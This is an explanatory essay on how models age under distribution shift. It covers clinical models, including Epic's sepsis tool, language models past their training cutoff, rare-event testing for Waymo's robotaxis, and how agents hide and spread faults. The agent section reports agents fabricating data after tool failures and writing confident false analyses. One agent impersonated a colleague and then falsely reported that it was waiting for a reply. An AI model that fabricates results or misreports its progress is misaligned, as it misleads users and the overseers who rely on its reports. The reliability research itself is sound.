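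One collection contains 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell whether a portrait shows a male or a female student. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate within the training period. The best reached about 92.8%, but its accuracy fell by almost 14 percentage points on portraits from later years. The smallest of the plainer networks, which treat the image as one long list of numbers, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti also tested large models that other researchers had already trained on general images. They changed only a small final layer in these models, which lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

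Holzinger and Colletti explain that a network which fits a period closely relies on its most distinctive details, such as hairstyles and clothing, and these change first. They warn that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. It may still be the right choice, because the convolutional networks averaged about 79% on later years, compared with 62% for the plain network. Their lead disappeared only on the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing.

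In online product reviews from 2014 to 2023, the gap narrowed much more. Networks that read the words in order had the lowest error at first, 0.680 on a scale based on squared differences in star ratings, but their error grew by up to 0.128 on later reviews. A simpler network that ignored word order started with an error of about 0.761, which grew by less than 0.09. The networks weren't matched for size, and error sometimes grew more slowly in smaller versions of the same network, so design may not explain all of the difference in growth.

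Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied a task with much higher stakes, predicting suicide attempts within a year from health records. They used records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, from 2005 to 2021, and tested the models again on patients at Duke University's hospitals. Their measure of ageing compares an old model with one trained in the year of the test:

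relative loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so this is the share of useful ranking ability that the model has lost. If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

| Training method | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All records up to the training year | 5.1% | 12.1% |
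| ADAPT, which prepares for drift | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst past year | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Models trained only on the latest year did worse, with performance falling by more than 17% after eight years. Maximin's performance declined slowly, mainly because it started low. The worst AUC for a new Maximin model was 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT.

The period included the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On patients from 2020, a model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one trained on records up to 2015. Moving to another hospital system had less consistent effects. ADAPT's average AUC was higher at Duke (0.846) than at Mass General Brigham (0.815) when the training and test years were the same, but lower at Duke (0.800 compared with 0.881) when models from earlier years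 were tested on patients from 2020.

### Preparing a model for data that do not exist yet

If models changed steadily from year to year, a developer might predict what next year's model should look like. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news text, research papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits, using only data from the past. Some methods averaged the weights of earlier models. Another extended the most recent change:

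predicted weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

Here α sets how far to continue in the same direction. α is hard to choose because the developer has no future data to test it on.

None of the methods reliably beat using the latest model, and most did worse. When the researchers used future data to find the best α, it was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that the weights should have been moved back towards the older model. Shrinking all the latest weights slightly helped on news text, possibly by making the model less overconfident, but gave poor results on the other collections. Standard methods for coping with unfamiliar data or preventing forgetting didn't consistently beat the latest model either.

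Madaan and colleagues think the reason for this is fundamental. The same past can lead to many different futures, so no method can work for all of them without assuming something about how the data will change. These experiments used models of up to 770 million weights, which is small by current standards, but the argument doesn't depend on model size.

Xiong and colleagues' method, ADAPT, makes such an assumption explicit. It fits a simple model to each past year and treats weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. It discards the mixtures that predict current patients badly, then chooses the model that does best in its worst case across the remaining mixtures. This worked for the suicide-risk models, which suggests that later years did resemble mixtures of earlier ones. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.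 They tested their own method on only one medical task, so its advantage has yet to be demonstrated on others.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The alerts also missed 67% of the patients who developed it.

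Much of the gap in this case, which is often used as an example of distribution shift, came from differences in how the two evaluations were done. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after treatment had begun. Because the two results measure different things, the gap between them does not show how much the patients differed.

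*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later checks of the sepsis model at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. COVID-19 then changed hospitals' patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

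Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. But at a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

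The four systems also needed very different thresholds, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, to catch the same share of cases. Differences in sepsis rates alone can't explain the results. The University of Michigan had more than twice the sepsis rate of MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland (4.1% against 1.8% of the visits analysed), so label shift alone would have made Michigan's alerts more reliable than MetroHealth's. But 13% of Michigan's flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients were more complex, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of those without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

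All four systems had trained the second version locally, so the study can't separate the benefit of local training from that of the new design. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. They trained it on patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Weekly checks found no decline during those months, but the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. On the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common early step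 when sepsis is suspected.

### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model is trained on text written before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. After that date, users mention new events and words that were not in its training data, and the correct answers to some old questions change, for example when a country elects a new president.

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on new Korean words dated by first recorded use. The 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words from before their cutoff and 11.1% of those from after it. The second figure is above zero partly because some new words can be worked out from their parts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, defined 57.5% of the earlier words and 19.5% of the later ones. Seeing the word used in a single sentence raised the commercial models' average for later words to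 31.2%. They chose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence 83.3% of the time, so a multiple-choice test would have made the problem look much smaller.

The cutoff is not a sharp boundary. Five models tracked year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their cutoff year. *LLMLagBench (2025)* reports that a single model can have several partial cutoffs because different stages of training add different knowledge. It also reports that providers' declared cutoff dates can be wrong by months or years. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, which makes them more prone to inventing an answer.

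How much a model appears to age also depends on the wording of the test questions. In *Test of Time (2025)*, three older GPT models did 1.0 to 7.6 percentage points worse on events after their cutoff when the questions used Wikipedia's exact wording. When another model reworded the questions, two of the drops shrank, and GPT-4 did 2.8 points better on the later events. Some of the apparent ageing may therefore come from familiar wording in the older questions. *Asking For An Old Friend (2026)* summarises earlier experiments in which newer language models were more capable overall but often declined faster on questions about the future.

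Software can supply a recent document with the question, but the model has little knowledge of recent events to check it against. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news-style passages that supported either the true answer or a false one. With a true passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 92.3% of questions about events before its cutoff and 86.9% of questions about later events. With a false passage, it gave the false answer to 42.7% of questions about the earlier events and 92.0% of questions about the later ones.

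Telling the model to check the passage's reliability before answering from it did not help much. GPT-5.1 still gave the false answer for 91.2% of later events. For earlier events, the figure rose to 74.8% because the instruction also told the model to prioritize the passage over its own knowledge. Supplied documents therefore keep a model current only if someone else makes sure they are correct.

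### Retraining, adaptation or broader training data

There is a strong case for regular retraining when new data with correct answers are easy to get. Madaan and colleagues compared a news model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The old model predicted later news less well, with 30% higher perplexity. Retraining can also handle concept shift, since the new data contain the new answers.

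Xiong and colleagues object that hospitals often can't retrain frequently, because experts have to label new cases, computing costs money and regulators may have to approve the changes. There may also be too little recent data to train on alone. When tested on patients from the same year, their models trained only on that year's data had an average AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.800 for models also trained on all earlier years. Guan and colleagues add that an update can make a model forget rare diseases or small patient groups that barely appear in the new data.

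These results seem to conflict with those of Madaan and colleagues, who found the latest model hard to outperform. Different training methods may explain this. Madaan and colleagues started each update from the previous model's weights, so the new model kept some of what the previous one had learned from earlier data, while Xiong and colleagues trained their one-year models from scratch. Suicide attempts are also rare, so one year of records contains few examples, whereas a month of news contains a great deal of text.

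Developers can update a language model by continuing its original training on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs (2026)* tested six small models on questions about events later than anything in the added text. Five improved, but the average gain was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sixth, which had originally trained on the most data, did not improve. Newer text seems to help models slightly with later events, but its main use is to teach them about events that have already happened.

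Adapting a model in use is quicker because it changes the model, or the information the model receives, where the model operates. Training the second Epic model locally and providing example sentences for new Korean words both had good results. Some methods continuously adjust a model to the inputs it receives. Without correct answers, such a method can adapt to a change in P(*x*) but cannot learn that the same input now needs a different answer.

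Training on larger and more varied data, which some hope will avoid much of this work, brought small and uneven gains for the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested. In Holzinger and Colletti's tests, models already trained on broad data lost accuracy more slowly on portraits and reviews but started out less accurate. One of them, DeBERTa-v3, was the steadiest of all the models on reviews but lost about twice as much accuracy as most others when sorting research papers by subject.

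More data from before the cutoff can't include words coined later, but a more capable model can better infer what such words mean from an example. Given one example sentence, GPT-3.5 Turbo defined 5.3% of the Korean words from after its cutoff, while GPT-5 defined 49.4% of those from after its own. Broad training and adaptation during use may therefore work best together.

Some shifts need no remedy. In the research-paper task, topics and terminology changed between 2000 and 2025, but most models lost only about three points of AUC because the language model they were built on had already learned the vocabulary. Guan and colleagues describe hospital mortality models in Maryland that remained effective for more than a year after training. A shift can also raise accuracy by bringing easier cases. If the bank's customers all went back to paying in shops, its error rate would fall from 2.6% to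 2% without any change to the model. Retraining then would cost money and risk introducing new faults, for example from damaged records in the latest data.

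## Edge cases and the limits of testing for rare events

An edge case can make a model fail even when the data distribution hasn't shifted, because such cases were always rare. Edge cases matter more when a system is used more. A situation that arises once in a million trips would come up about once in a thousand years for someone who drives 1,000 trips a year, but about every two weeks for a driverless taxi service that makes 500,000 trips a week. The service's cars also run the same software, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all of them.

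### Rare combinations of ordinary conditions

Many edge cases are combinations of familiar conditions. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco stranded dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The trouble came from holiday crowds, traffic jams and low batteries occurring together.

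A calculation with invented numbers shows why testers miss such combinations. Suppose engineers list 20 conditions, such as rain, roadworks or a low battery, and each occurs independently on 5% of trips.

| Conditions present together | Possible combinations | How often a particular one occurs | Share that a million test trips would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 1 trip in 8,000 | 0% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1 trip in 160,000 | 0.2% |
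| 5 | 15,504 | 1 trip in 3.2 million | 73% |
| 6 | 38,760 | 1 trip in 64 million | 98% |

Any particular set of five is very rare, but about one trip in 390 includes at least five of the conditions. At 500,000 trips a week, that is roughly 1,300 trips, many of them with a combination that never came up in testing. A storm brings rain, floods and power cuts at once, so some combinations are much more common than in this calculation, which treats the conditions as independent.

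### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a bank tests its fraud model on 10,000 honest payments and the model wrongly blocks none of them. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the payments are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

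(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the bank, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If it handles a million honest payments a day, it could still be blocking 300 of them.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 per 100 million)) without a death.

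That is the most favourable case, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Once deaths occur, the company has to estimate their rate. With *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

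| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A smaller improvement takes even more driving to prove. Showing that a car causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

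Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the first figure in the table, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Fleets are now much larger. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the same pace, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over three months and 8.8 billion in nine years. But most of these miles come after release, with passengers in the cars, so they can't help anyone decide whether to release the cars.

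The formula also holds only under certain conditions. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), from an engineers' mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, points out that the driverless fleet must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban streets provide little evidence about safety in snow. The car must also stay the same, so strictly speaking every software update restarts the count, although a small update probably leaves most of the old evidence relevant.

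Large differences in more common outcomes are much easier to establish. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. This is the company's own figure. It is also an average over all its driving there, which can look excellent even if the whole fleet does badly on one unusual evening.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

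The rule of three concerns one kind of failure at a time. A developer may also want to know how often the system will meet a situation that its records do not contain at all. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / *n*

To see why this works, suppose we remove one trip at random from the records and look for its type among the rest. We won't find it only if that type occurred exactly once. The share of trips whose type occurred once is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen trip is of a different type from all the others, and the chance that the next trip will be of a new type is nearly the same.

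Suppose a taxi company sorts 1,000,000 trips by the types of situations they contained and finds 120 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next trip includes a new type is about 120/1,000,000, or 0.012%. If the company runs 500,000 trips a week, it should expect about 60 such trips next week. Most will probably be harmless, because the formula estimates how often new situations occur, not how dangerous they are.

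The number of situation types that engineers see only once depends on how finely they divide the types. If they record "dark traffic light" as one type, they will find fewer of these than if they separate dark lights by weather, time of day and whether police are present. Someone also has to notice that a trip was unusual, which is hard if the software recorded it as routine.

Both formulas assume that future trips come from the same distribution as past ones, so they fail under distribution shift. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger service, approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state and its use of a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A count of cases seen only once in the old area with the old vehicle can't show how many unforeseen cases will arise in the new area or with the new vehicle.

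The other assumption is that trips are independent, which fails when one event affects a whole city. At 500,000 trips a week, a million trips cover only two weeks. For a citywide blackout, the independent trials are closer to days than to trips, so the records contain almost no evidence about blackouts. Fourteen days without one give an upper bound on their frequency of roughly one day in five.

### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

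On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it began operating, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

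Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the CPUC. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above the usual level. Replies took longer, and some cars stood waiting for them at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from the March hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, so outsiders can't reconstruct the backlog, but an invented example can show how one could arise. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car needs help 1% of the time, and the staff can help 20 cars at once. On average eight cars need help, and if each car needs help independently of the others, more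 than 20 need it at once less than 0.01% of the time. If a blackout raises the figure to 5% for every car, an average of 40 cars need help, twice what the staff can handle, and the queue grows until the blackout ends.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition, which covers stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

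*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars were still on the streets. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were on hold for most of the total call time. One call, including time on hold, lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. The agency says its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself.

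The cars did well at individual intersections. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a single car tested at a single dark signal would very likely have passed. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars met the same rare condition at once and depended on the same small group of people. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the cars were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

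Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer requests. At the hearing, the company described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems, but did not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

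### Repairs and new variants in 2026

Later events in 2026 suggest that fixing one rare failure does not remove similar ones. In May, Waymo recalled its driving software because cars could enter flooded roads too deep to cross and risk losing control (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). But during a storm on 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*). Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can fail together, even if nobody has found the particular weakness.

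Freeways had a similar history. Waymo stopped using them in May after cars drove into construction zones. It updated the software to handle roadworks and emergency closures better, and prepared to return in late July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). In November, the company recalled all 4,488 cars after some entered closed freeway lanes, and announced another recall the same day because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed lanes in November may have differed from those in the spring in ways that matter to the software, but a human driver would treat them as the same problem.

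### What simulation can add

Scenario testing lets developers expose driving software to rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. They describe a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, and run the software through it in a simulator. They can vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the state of the road, and repeat the whole set for every new software version without endangering anyone. A collection of such situations is called a scenario library.

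Simulation can also estimate the rate of events too rare to measure directly. Suppose one trip in 100,000 includes a dark traffic signal in heavy rain. A developer simulates 10,000 such crossings, and the car makes a dangerous mistake in 200 of them, or 2%. The expected rate on the road is then 0.02 × 1/100,000, or one mistake in five million trips. A service with 500,000 trips a week would see about one case every ten weeks. The method is a form of the reweighting used for covariate shift, in which the simulated cases count for much less because the developer made them artificially common. The estimate can be wrong if the developer misjudges how often the situation occurs or if the simulated car's mistakes don't closely match those of a real one.

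Software can also combine conditions systematically. With the 20 conditions from the earlier example, a simulator could run all 15,504 sets of five, while a million real trips would miss most of them.

The main objection is that a scenario library contains only what someone thought of. A program can combine 20 listed conditions in every possible way and still miss a condition that isn't on the list. For example, a simulated blackout may include dark traffic lights but go smoothly because the simulator contains only one car and a remote assistant who always answers promptly. Developers can reduce the problem by adding situations recorded on real roads. They can also roughly measure the library's gaps by checking what share of new trips contain something it lacks. Both methods work only for situations that have already happened.

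Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests to supplement road driving, but expected uncertainty to remain. They suggested that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use. A pilot exposes fewer people to unknown faults, but a small one could not have revealed the backlog in San Francisco, because a few dozen cars would not have overloaded the remote staff.

Some of the missing scenarios are easy to imagine. Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", but San Francisco's agencies replied that power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen. They asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises in which companies and emergency services rehearse a disaster. These exercises would test the hotline and the remote staff as well as the cars. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness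 during crises*, Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, which could cut power, block roads and disrupt phone networks at the same time.

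## How agents hide, repeat and spread faults

A Waymo car that reached a dark traffic signal could stop and request confirmation from a remote worker, but an agent built on a language model often carries on by itself. When an ordinary program's database call fails, the program receives an error code and either handles it or crashes. In an agent, the harness usually adds the tool's reply to the prompt as text, whether it is a result or an error message, and the model continues from there, as it can from almost any text.

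This helps when the message is "file not found" and the agent looks in another folder. But the model can also write a fluent answer that hides the error, repeat an action that has already taken effect, or save a wrong result that later steps treat as fact.

### How an error message became a news analysis

*When Errors Become Narratives*, by independent researcher Wu (2026), describes a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, such as a nightly search for themes in saved notes, and sends the results over chat apps. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its code and configuration.

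Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | A standard text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and worked without it for five days |
| Errors lost or diluted on the way | 5 | Three programs in a row dropped part of an error message, so the alert didn't give the cause |
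| Errors turned into false statements | 4 | A model wrote about a crisis that had not happened |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false crisis began with a single malformed character:

1. The nightly job collected material from about 290 notes, including text from a web page that contained the character.
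2. The character interrupted the program that was writing a request to a language model. The request went out incomplete and came back with the error "400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function wrote this error to the same output channel as the results, so the job stored the error text in its data cache as if it were a finding.
4. A second request gave a language model the contents of the cache and told it to find themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
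5. The assistant sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was one redirection in a script, which sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel. The model was not faulty and had processed the text it received as it was trained to.

In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In a third, a model read a list of research papers and announced a software release that never happened. In the fourth, after a request failed, a fallback script rather than a model filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a language model had written it.

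Controlled tests show that this happens in other systems too. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents whose tools failed made up data 17.3% of the time. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced the rate to 13.7%, but it didn't help when a tool returned only part of the data, because an agent won't report missing data it hasn't detected.

Empty results cause a milder problem. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 agent runs that ended with a search that found nothing. Most of the answers were suitably cautious. In 11 runs the agent tried other search terms, but none worked, because it was guessing synonyms for category names it had never seen. One model made up a figure in eight of its runs, such as an estimate that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.

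Test scores may not show developers when an agent has invented a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks score an invented value the same as an honest report of failure, since neither is the correct answer.

### Who noticed the silent failures

A person found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study by noticing a problem with the assistant's output, such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, which kept finding more than the automated checks did.

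Wu also compared the first 15 incidents with the system's automated audit. As it stood before each incident, the audit would have prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added afterwards, it at least partly blocks repeats of 13. In 12 cases the audit had missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The same difficulty limits scenario libraries for driverless cars.

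For months, 67 checks passed every day without testing anything, because the audit program looked for their code under the wrong name and ran an empty line instead. Wu discovered this when a new check passed even after Wu had broken the system on purpose to confirm that the check would fail.

The longest undetected failure had a similar cause. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS blocked programs started by the scheduler from accessing the drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

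In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the surrounding software had reserved. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a short code when it had nothing to report. Another program removed the code from outgoing messages, so users who wrote to the assistant received no reply.

These figures describe one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped write the software, the postmortems and the paper. No independent reviewer checked their classifications. The study includes only incidents that the tests had missed, so it can't show what share of all faults tests catch. It also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

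### How one mistake spreads through a task

An agent's early mistake can affect every later step, because each step builds on the text of earlier ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the first harmful error in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. This error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or a tool's reply contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

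In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Claude read and labelled these runs, so the percentages depend on its judgement. All the runs had failed, so they can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. A simple text search, which did not depend on Claude's labels, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the work in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. The harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written.

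Many agents also save notes for later use, and these can carry an error into other tasks. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory. At the end of the conversation, 80% of them were still there, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers quoted the false record. A model looking for the fault without any feedback found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases.

Deleting a bad record only partly fixes the problem, because the agent may need the information the record should have contained. In *StateWise* (2026), agents scored 80.7% on a measure of task performance when one important record was correct and 45.3% when it was missing. Scores were only modestly lower when the record was false than when it was missing.

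An agent's memory can also lose the record of a failure. *AMBER* (2026) describes a web agent that repeatedly issued a command the browser had rejected. In one task, its memory recorded the command as done, and the agent issued it seven times. In another, its memory dropped the error, and the agent issued the command eight times. The Claude Code bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning caused similar repetition.

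### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

Some repeated actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier's $400 invoice. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. The agent receives only a timeout, as it would if the bank had never received the request.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three ways an agent can act without knowing the outcome. Each is wrong in one of the two cases.

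| Agent's reaction | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The supplier receives $800 | The supplier receives $400, as intended |
| Assume success | The supplier has $400, as intended | The supplier receives nothing |
| Request a refund | The supplier returns the $400, and the agent can start again | The supplier refunds money it never received |

Databases have long handled this situation with recovery procedures in which all the participants exchange messages until they agree on the outcome. An outside company's tool normally doesn't take part in such a procedure, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers some way to check it.

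Tool descriptions rarely include protections against the effects of repeated calls in a standard form. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The standard has an annotation for marking a tool as safe to call repeatedly, but its annotations can't describe how to check the outcome of an earlier call or reverse it. Of the tools collected, 26.0% had no annotations. The share rises to 47.2% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Some tools may have protections that their descriptions omit, but an agent that doesn't know about them can't rely on them.

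### Checking first, waiting and using keys

An agent can avoid paying twice by checking whether the first payment went through before it tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this check and warns against treating "no response" as "no effect". Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well the check works in 25,930 simulated tasks with nine models. The six strongest, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked first. When only the acknowledgement was missing, they duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases.

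The same six models did much worse when the original request was only delayed. Suppose the agent requests the payment at 14:00:00 and the request gets stuck for 90 seconds. The agent sees a timeout, checks the account at 14:00:30, finds no payment and pays again. At 14:01:30 the first request reaches the bank, and the supplier has now been paid twice, for a total of $800. The models duplicated the action in 56% of such cases. They did so 74% of the time when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

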